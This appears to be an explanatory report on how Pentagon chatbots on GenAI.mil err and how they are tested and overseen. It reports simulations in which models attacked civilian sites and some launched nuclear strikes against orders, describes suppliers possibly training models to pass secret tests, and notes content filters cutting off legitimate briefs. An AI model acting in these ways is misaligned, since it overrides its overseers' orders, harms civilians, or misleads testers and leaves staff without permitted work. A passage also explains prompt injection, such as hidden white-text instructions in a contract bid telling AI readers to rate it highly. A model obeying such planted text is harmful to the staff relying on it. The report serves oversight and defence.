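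The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to avoid trained refusals, even though these still work on a network the supplier can't see. A supplier could reduce its legal risk by selling the Pentagon a version with as few refusals as possible and relying on contract terms instead, as Anthropic already did for the two limits that began the dispute.

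## How do the models and their users go wrong?

An officer can more easily notice that a chatbot has refused a request than that its answer leaves out something important, states a guess as fact or simply agrees with what the question assumed. Researchers have measured some of these faults in recent models, mostly by giving the models invented military problems. The harm a fault does also depends on whether the reader trusts the answer too much or too little.

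### What a planning brief leaves out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on work close to that of the Army corps that wrote an operations order on GenAI.mil. The models had to write a mission analysis for each of ten invented crises. A mission analysis is the brief in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten crises, each a point that a sound brief should make or a mistake it should avoid.

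In one crisis scenario, US forces enforce a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians while the staff has orders to prepare plans for regime change. A brief passes one grading item only if it points out the tension between these tasks and the need to keep them separate.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models, the briefs made 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that the staff had to infer. The models did worst at listing what the commander still needed to know before deciding. About 60 per cent of the missed points were simply left out of the brief. A commander can't find these omissions by reading the brief more carefully, because every sentence in it may be true.

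The average brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, such as reporting a finding as confirmed when the intelligence supported it with only moderate confidence. A mistake like that could lead forces to board a ship because of a chatbot's guess about its cargo. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, about three per brief, but ranked only fifth for the points it covered, so a buyer has to decide whether mistakes or omissions are worse. A content filter cut off every brief by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one crisis and four of the five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation.

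These scores are hard to interpret because the test includes no briefs written by people. Experienced planners might also fall well short of full marks, since the researchers capped each brief at 3,000 words, or about 24 words per item in an average crisis. Another language model graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority view of four human planners slightly more than the planners agreed with one another, but the planners agreed only moderately, which suggests that some items are matters of opinion. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon and could gain from a finding that ordinary chatbots fall short.

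### Invented facts, agreement and hidden instructions

Only 1.6 per cent of the missed points in that test involved incorrect or unsupported content, but this figure does not measure how often models invent facts, because the grading model was given the briefs and the items but not the documents. It could detect a made-up unit or date only if the invention contradicted an item.

To catch an invented fact, a reader has to check the sources. Links from each statement to its source make this quicker, but they don't help the reader find omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

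A model's agreement with the user is harder to notice, because the user expected that answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes a test of fourteen leading models on artificial data with a known correct conclusion, so the researchers could tell when pressure towards a different conclusion changed the result. The models that were most often right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to shift under pressure. The test concerned research analysis, so the size of the effect may differ in military work. But accuracy scores come from neutral questions, so buyers who rely on them could choose a model that shifts easily under pressure.

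An intelligence analyst can apply this pressure without meaning to. The question "Which of these messages show that the commander is at the farm?" encourages the model to find some, while "Where do these messages place the commander?" leaves the answer open. An analyst who already believes the commander is at the farm will probably ask the first question and treat the reply as independent support.

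People can also write instructions into a document for a model to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and any attached files as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the files' contents. A company bidding for a contract could, for example, add a line telling any software that reads its offer to rate it highly, and hide the line from people by using white letters on a white page. A chatbot that followed such an instruction would usually produce a skewed summary, but an agent with access to email or personnel records could also send files or change entries.

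Intelligence staff are especially exposed because the enemy writes much of what they read. A force that expects its messages to end up in a language model can plant text to mislead the model, as armies have long planted false papers for human analysts. Limiting what an agent can do, and having a person approve anything it sends or changes, reduces the damage even when nobody notices the planted text.

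### What models recommend in a crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether language models push towards war, using 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and eight models. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models advised a nuclear-armed state to take one of five actions: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

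Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended an attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The rate was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. States differ in how readily they threaten nuclear use, so this gap isn't necessarily bias. The researchers collected no answers from human experts, so it is unclear whether 8 or 23 per cent is high.

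The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain part of this. Two officers who put the same question to the same chatbot could therefore get opposite advice without knowing it. Asking several times is an easy check, but a consistent answer can still be a bad one. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended a nuclear attack more often than any other model.

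In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a nuclear crisis from beginning to end. The models played 21 games, 329 turns in all, against one another and against copies of themselves. Every turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a ladder of 30, which ran from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each rung a number, up to 1,000, and measured escalation by the highest rung a side reached. The models saw descriptions of the rungs but not their numbers.

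In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear rung, and a rule that randomly made some moves more severe turned that choice into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

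Several features of the game probably raised these figures. The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further. Payne also told the models what kind of leader they were, and one leader had a high tolerance for risk. His count of tactical use includes every rung above that level, some of which are only threats. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

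Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. How often a model chooses nuclear weapons therefore seems to depend heavily on whether it answers one question or has to win a contest.

### Older war games

Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. All three models sometimes chose to attack civilian sites. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, almost four times as often as Gemini (0.90). The expected harm to civilians also rose as the conflicts went on.

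*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is older but offers the best comparison with people. It had 214 national security experts play a fictional US–China crisis in teams and compared them with teams simulated by language models. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Jensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can be more aggressive than experts. The models also simulated people poorly, because telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

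*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) began much of this research. The researchers tested five models, using each to run all eight nations in a simulation over 14 turns from three starting situations, and scored each action by its severity. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at the start, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models took violent or nuclear steps in rare cases. The 2026 paper also describes similar results from 2025 with twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

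### Playing a leader and advising one

These games are weak evidence of what happens when a headquarters uses a chatbot. In a game, the model's choice takes effect at once and the next turn builds on it, whereas a commander can reject a chatbot's recommendation, and the staff know things the model was not told. Officers can also ask for a different kind of answer. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with a "None of the above" option, the models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

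For a staff, the risk is more likely to be in which options reach the commander. If a chatbot drafts five courses of action and none involves giving any ground, as in Payne's games, officers may never discuss a concession. They could avoid this by asking for one, but only if they notice it is missing.

The tests also differ in how close their models are to those that the Pentagon uses.

| Study | Models tested | Connection with military service |
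|---|---|---|
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, October 2026 | Twenty, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 | Recent models from all three GenAI.mil suppliers |
| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two from current suppliers; the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | The same three companies, with older Gemini and Claude models |
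| Drinkall, October 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Older; Drinkall lists GPT-4o as cleared for classified use in January 2025 |
| Lamparth and colleagues; Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Models available by early 2024 | Historical |

Models from the same supplier can differ. Vincent names the companies cleared for classified networks, but not which model versions run there. The Pentagon's copies may also have their own instructions, documents and refusal settings. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately.

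### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer.

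In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which is a sensible response. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them.

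Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77 per cent correct in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which is probably much too high as a measure of distrust. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an algorithm, so the 702 members of the public should have produced about 1,560 easy rounds with an algorithm. The analysis has 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

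The public's answers came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge. An armed force that gives all its staff a chatbot and a short course could move many of them from distrust to over-reliance, at least for a time.

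None of these participants used a language model. They received a one-word identification, whereas a chatbot gives fluent reasons for its advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such explanations make advice seem more credible. Its review of earlier research also found that people skip checks most when they have a lot to do. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As chatbots improve, staff may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

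### Staff with the tool and staff without it

People also make serious mistakes without a chatbot. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's system had correctly identified it as civilian. Kahn and colleagues cite this case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. The missed note about the school in Minab was also a human error, as far as anyone has reported. A fair test would therefore compare similar staffs with and without a chatbot, which the GenAI.mil figures do not do. A model that gets 62 per cent of a brief right could still greatly help a tired planner.

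Few of the experiments compare people who received advice with people who didn't. Lafuente-Mercado et al. and Jensen et al. compared models with one another, and Lamparth et al. compared human teams with simulated ones. The aircraft experiment included participants who received no advice, but they had no chance to revise their answers, so they aren't a fair comparison.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared how pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, performed with and without AI, and with and without time pressure. Time pressure hurt their performance less when they had AI. They tended to keep their first opinion when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. But when they followed a wrong suggestion under time pressure, their performance fell more than the lack of time alone would explain.

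If military staff respond in the same way, a headquarters could do better on average with a chatbot but worse when the chatbot is wrong. The average probably matters most for travel claims, because someone can correct a bad claim later, but the rare bad case matters more for a target file or a report that sends troops to board a ship. A useful trial would plant errors in some of the files and score those files separately.

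## What must a model pass before staff may use it?

When the Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026, it announced that the chatbot was accredited to handle controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. It did not mention any test of the chatbot's accuracy or any trial with planted errors. The department may have tested accuracy without publishing the results, but the checks that officials have described, from contract to first user, mostly concern data protection.

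| Step | What it examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Price, permitted uses, data rights | Whether the model does the work well, unless the contract requires a test |
| Impact Level 5 accreditation | Whether the cloud service protects sensitive unclassified data | Whether the answers are right, and what staff do with them |
| Security testing | Weaknesses in the service | Mistakes that involve no security failure |
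| Authority to operate | Whether an official accepts the remaining security risk | Wrong answers that reach an authorised user in the normal way |
| Rules for users | Nothing; they tell staff what they may enter | Whether staff check the answers |

### Security checks

Vincent explains that Impact Levels apply to the cloud environments that host the Pentagon's data, not to the model. Assessors therefore need to know who can log in, where the data is stored and whether any of it could leak into the supplier's public service. The service would protect its users' data just as well if the model answered every question falsely.

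Preparing a model for GenAI.mil also requires security testing that involves the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to a former defence official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). DISA runs the Pentagon's networks, and the NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems. The article does not describe the tests or their results.

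Getting ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil took longer than OpenAI expected. The company announced the service on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June one of its managers still hoped to launch in early July, subject to certification, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. Staff got it 203 days after the announcement. Security testing took months, Defense One reported, but other causes, such as finding enough computing power, may explain some of the delay.

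The authority to operate comes at the end of a procedure. Staff first work out how much damage a breach would do, then choose and install security measures to match. An assessor checks the measures, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this procedure to AI and covers cybersecurity risk.

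Security specialists usually judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that only the right people can read the data, nobody has altered it without permission, and the system works when staff need it. A chatbot can meet all three conditions and still give a false answer, for example by inventing a paragraph of an Army regulation and sending it over an encrypted connection, within two seconds, to a clerk who is allowed to use the service.

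The security checks are still worth having, because nobody can undo a leak of weapon drawings, whereas a clerk can correct a mistake in a memo. Testers can also catch some faults in the model itself, for example by planting instructions in a document to see whether an agent sends files to a stranger. But these tests would not look for a planning brief that omits an important fact, because that is not a security failure.

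The Pentagon's new approach to cyber risk also encourages its offices to reuse one another's assessments. Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of chief information officer, called the approach a "cultural shift" with automation and continuous monitoring at its core. Reuse might have prevented the dispute of April 2025, when the Army blocked NIPRGPT although the Air Force had approved it. But an office that reuses an assessment learns only about what the original assessors examined. If they didn't test the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, that accuracy remains untested no matter how many offices reuse their work.

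### Rules for users

DefenseScoop's sources said that when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Pentagon had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. Most of the people DefenseScoop interviewed were struggling to decide how much to trust the service. Some were already using it for work "down to the tactical level".

The Navy's later rules on personal and health information also concern what staff enter. Users have to judge the answers, so they are the last accuracy check and perhaps the only one. The White House's June memorandum ordered a curriculum on AI for national security staff within 120 days, covering what current models can and can't do. A clerk can learn from a course to open the regulation before quoting it, but he can't learn how often the chatbot misquotes regulations unless someone has measured that.

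### How the Pentagon could test the answers

The Pentagon has published methods that go well beyond security. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides, divides testing into four parts. For a chatbot that summarises patrol reports, they might work like this:

- Model testing: experts list the main points of 500 reports, and testers count how many the model leaves out.
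- Systems integration testing: testers check that the file search finds the right report and that the model works reliably with the software around it.
- Operational testing: a staff uses the chatbot in a realistic exercise while someone playing the enemy plants false text.
- Human-systems testing: testers measure whether officers understand the situation better with the summaries, and whether they notice the mistakes.

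Accreditation covers part of the second item. The planted-error trial belongs to the fourth.

Later guidance is more detailed. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) introduced assessments that project leaders can use to put the Pentagon's rules on generative AI into practice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether officials apply the manual to chatbots bought as an office service. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on testing during development.

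Applying such guidance to GenAI.mil would mean testing one task at a time, perhaps starting with the most common requests, such as questions about regulations. In May 2025, when the Naval Postgraduate School published *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, researchers were still working on how to test these products before purchase. The Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI the following month.

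The best-known published trial in which staff probed chatbots took place in military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the CDAO and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, recruited more than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts. They used red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reported that they compared three language models. The participants tested summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The CDAO had also run an exercise in spring 2024 that paid people for finding faults.

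The medical trial used suitable testers, since a doctor can notice that a summary has left out an allergy and a security engineer probably can't. But the 800 findings don't give an error rate, because the participants were looking for faults and the total means little without the number of attempts. They also called the findings "potential", so some may not be real faults. The trial has little direct bearing on GenAI.mil because the Navy forbids its staff to enter protected health information there, which rules out summarising most clinical notes. Its more lasting product may be the test data that the CDAO planned to build from it for judging later models.

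### Federal testing before release

Some evidence could come from outside the Pentagon. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' ability in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

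Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

A covered model is one that could do serious damage to computer systems, or help to defend them. This is useful to know before connecting a model to a military network, but it does not show whether the model summarises a patrol report correctly. A model that is poor at hacking could also be poor at summaries, and the scheme would not detect this because there would be no reason to look further at a model below the threshold.

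The scheme may also miss some dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that officials could draw the criteria narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short. The order did not define a covered model and gave agencies until 1 August to set the threshold. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) found no specifics on safety testing in the order.

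The Commerce Department already had voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. OpenAI has suggested that the centre could host federal testing, Broadband Breakfast reported. The centre could in principle test accuracy too, but an agency that tests models for the whole country is unlikely to know what a brigade's intelligence section needs from a summary.

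The executive order might save the Pentagon time. The NSA takes part in both the federal scheme and the security testing for GenAI.mil, so it could start that testing while working on the federal scheme. That depends on the terms of early access, because the order lets developers restrict how the government uses their unreleased models.

### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose the Pentagon did test a chatbot's accuracy by putting 3,000 requests to it, and experts found no serious mistake in any of the answers. If the chance of a serious mistake is *p* for each request, the chance of 3,000 clean answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The testers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of serious mistakes is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but they couldn't rule out lower rates.

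At a rate of one serious mistake per 1,000 requests, a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 such mistakes daily. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't rule out either. The million is illustrative, but GenAI.mil averaged roughly half that many requests per working day in its first months and has grown since.

As a general rule, a chatbot that passes *n* tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 requests would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, 3,000 tests take 500 hours and 300,000 take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A second language model could check the answers faster, but somebody would have to measure how often it misses mistakes.

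The calculation also assumes that the tests are representative and independent. Error-free results on travel claims are weak evidence that a model can handle operations orders. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 questions are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. Requests chosen to trick the model, as in the medical trial, reveal faults that ordinary requests rarely trigger, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

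A perfect score is also unlikely for harder work, because even the best models still leave a lot out of planning briefs. For such tasks, the number of mistakes users catch matters most in practice, and testing the model alone cannot measure it.

### When the model changes after approval

Testers examine one version of a model with particular instructions, filters and tools. If the supplier changes any of these, the results describe a product that staff no longer use. A new model may be better on average but worse at one task. For example, staff may stop checking dates because the old version always listed them correctly, and the new version may get them wrong.

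A change to the model could also simultaneously alter the behavior of every agent that staff have built on it. The agents' owners would have no particular reason to retest them, because nothing on their screens would look different.

Adding tools to a chatbot can matter more than changing its model. The Department of War said that ChatGPT Mil would gain features over time. If engineers connected it to email, a planted instruction could make it send messages as well as spoil a summary. A test that examined only the chatbot's written answers would miss this danger, because those answers might be the same before and after the change.

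Staff can change how they use a model even if the supplier changes nothing. A unit that starts by asking for memos may be drafting operations orders three months later, with the same model and the same approval. Testing the model on memos would give the unit very little evidence of how it performs on orders.

The White House's June memorandum tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define "materially". A new model would surely count, but a supplier might not report a small change to a filter, even though it could block legitimate requests.

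Running the same tests on every version of a model is more practical than freezing one approved version. Freezing would avoid these surprises, but staff would be left with the version's known faults and might have to wait for security fixes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the CDAO repeat benchmark tests throughout a model's life, store the benchmarks in one place and red-team models before deployment. The tests would have to stay secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them.

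The same presidential memorandum ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence had to submit for review by 3 October. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the methods ought to cover accuracy. The memorandum set the same deadline for procurement changes that would bring the newest models into service faster, so agencies that meet both orders will have less time to run the improved tests.

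### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 2026 created the Barrier Removal Board to clear away delays. The Department of War's list of "blockers" to AI included authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The board meets monthly in the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision.

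According to Air University, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats these barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This view has considerable merit. In *Outpaced*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) writes that people describe the approval process as slow, duplicative and ineffective, and calls federal cybersecurity compliance a major barrier between American technology and the forces that need it. After a seven-month wait, staff may receive a model whose successor is already on sale. The older model may make more mistakes than a new one that nobody has finished testing. Staff who have to wait may also paste sensitive material into a public chatbot, as the Pentagon's generative AI task force feared in 2024.

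Instead of long trials, the memorandum tells the CDAO to give tools to users, gather their feedback "within days not years" and measure how much the tools are used and what difference they make. Future funding is to depend mainly on those measures. This works well for many faults, because users soon complain about a chatbot that crashes or can't open a spreadsheet. They are much less likely to complain about a fact missing from a summary, because they don't know that it is missing. A chatbot that gives confident, wrong answers could therefore still be heavily used.

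A second objection is that the board's power to waive rules may affect accuracy testing most, where there is already the least evidence. Congress requires agencies to secure their information systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, so the board could simplify the approval procedure but not remove the duty behind it. But most of the guidance on testing chatbots' answers is the Pentagon's own policy. The office that published the 2025 testing guidebook also reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the current holder of that post runs the board and is responsible for speed.

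GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". He may be right about the race between countries, but his office still has to distinguish between the delays it removes. If the Army has already scanned a system for weaknesses, the Navy loses little by accepting the result. Skipping the only test of whether the system's summaries are accurate also saves time, but it leaves staff to discover the mistakes as they work. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of what the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell which kind of delay the board has been removing.

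## Who checks that the rules are kept?

Suppose a headquarters lets analysts use a chatbot on a secret network to summarise intercepted messages for target files, provided they read the originals first. A hurried analyst could file the summary without opening the originals, and the file would look the same. Whether anyone finds out depends on who may use the network, how much time those people have, and whether they have a reason to check.

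The people who could check have very different powers:

| Checker | What it can do | Who it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| The CDAO's Responsible AI Division | Write guidance, supply tools and training | The under secretary for research and engineering, through the CDAO's head |
| Commanders and their lawyers | Allow or forbid a use, reject a target, discipline staff | The chain of command |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Read records, interview staff, recommend changes | The defense secretary, with a duty to report to Congress |
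| GAO | Audit programmes, recommend changes | Congress |
| Congress | Pass laws, withhold money, demand documents and testimony | Voters |
| Courts | Order officials to stop something or release documents | Nobody in the government, but someone has to sue first |

Normally, only commanders can stop a use of a chatbot the same day. The inspector general and GAO can't order changes, so they depend on the Pentagon or Congress to act on their findings.

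### The Responsible AI tenets

The Pentagon's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, which it calls "Responsible AI", grew out of the ethical principles of 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memorandum with six tenets for putting those principles into practice. They call for oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, among other things. A 2022 implementation plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". Under that plan, the CDAO writes the guidance, and the armed services, agencies and commands carry it out with their own staff and money, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026.

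Much of this depends on goodwill, because an official who neglects the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI isn't disobeying an order. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the people who build the Pentagon's AI understand that the tenets are important, but she said the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

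The secretary can also change what "Responsible AI" covers. In GAO's account, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy "clarified" that the term means using models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The 2021 tenets deal with how the Pentagon should supervise its own AI. Hegseth's addition is about what suppliers may forbid, so a project could meet his condition without anybody monitoring the project.

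### An office with three people

The Responsible AI Division helps the rest of the department apply the tenets. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's job was both to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring and to streamline the rules that get in the way of adoption. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. It had filled three of them by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

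CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the other seven positions while the office was restructuring. The restructuring followed a change in August 2025, when the CDAO's head stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and the office moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. The division's staff now work for the under secretary, who also runs the board that removes barriers to AI.

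EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and that officials thought the true total was probably higher. That is at least 126 uses for each of the division's three people. The services are supposed to do most of the checking themselves, but three people can't give them much help.

The services and agencies compare their problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the division had been too busy, partly with guidance on generative AI. The CDAO had announced its generative AI toolkit in 2024, so that work better explains why the meetings stopped than why they took so long to resume. In June and July 2025, while the council was not meeting, the Pentagon signed its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and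 xAI. The council might have had no say in them, but the services lacked their usual place to ask how to test and monitor what the companies would deliver.

Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often they meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said the Pentagon had plenty of leading officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

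### What ten project teams told the auditors

In the summer of 2025 GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. It chose five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies, two of which do intelligence work. The answers, as EconoTimes and KJZZ report them, were mixed:

- Four respondents reported no project requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets.
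- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring.
- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so requirements may come later. The answer about risks is hard to interpret, since a team that has found no risks may have a safe tool or may not have looked. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't show how common any of this is across the department.

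Most of the ten projects were not chatbots. They included target recognition, processing of surveillance material and support for tactical decisions, although at least one involved AI agents. The survey also closed about four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it can't show what share of chatbot uses lack requirements or monitoring.

Software that recognises targets has one job, so a requirement for it is fairly easy to write. For instance, it might have to find 95 of 100 tanks hidden under trees with no more than five false alarms. If some teams with narrow tools had no requirements that matched the tenets, units are unlikely to do better with a chatbot that staff use for whatever they like. Monitoring is probably harder too, because an analyst can often establish later whether the object in a photograph was a tank, but to check a summary somebody has to read the documents again.

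Bot Mutiny reports two comments from the survey that apply directly to chatbots. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said it had too little insight into the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The chatbots now moving onto classified networks come from companies that keep those details private.

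### The Pentagon's response

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not made the changes by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. The review had been out for only eight days, so the lack of changes isn't a sign of refusal.

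GAO had earlier asked the CDAO to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and estimated that it would finish a related recommendation by the end of March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update on either. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier recommendations about the AI workforce and about who does what when offices work together on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

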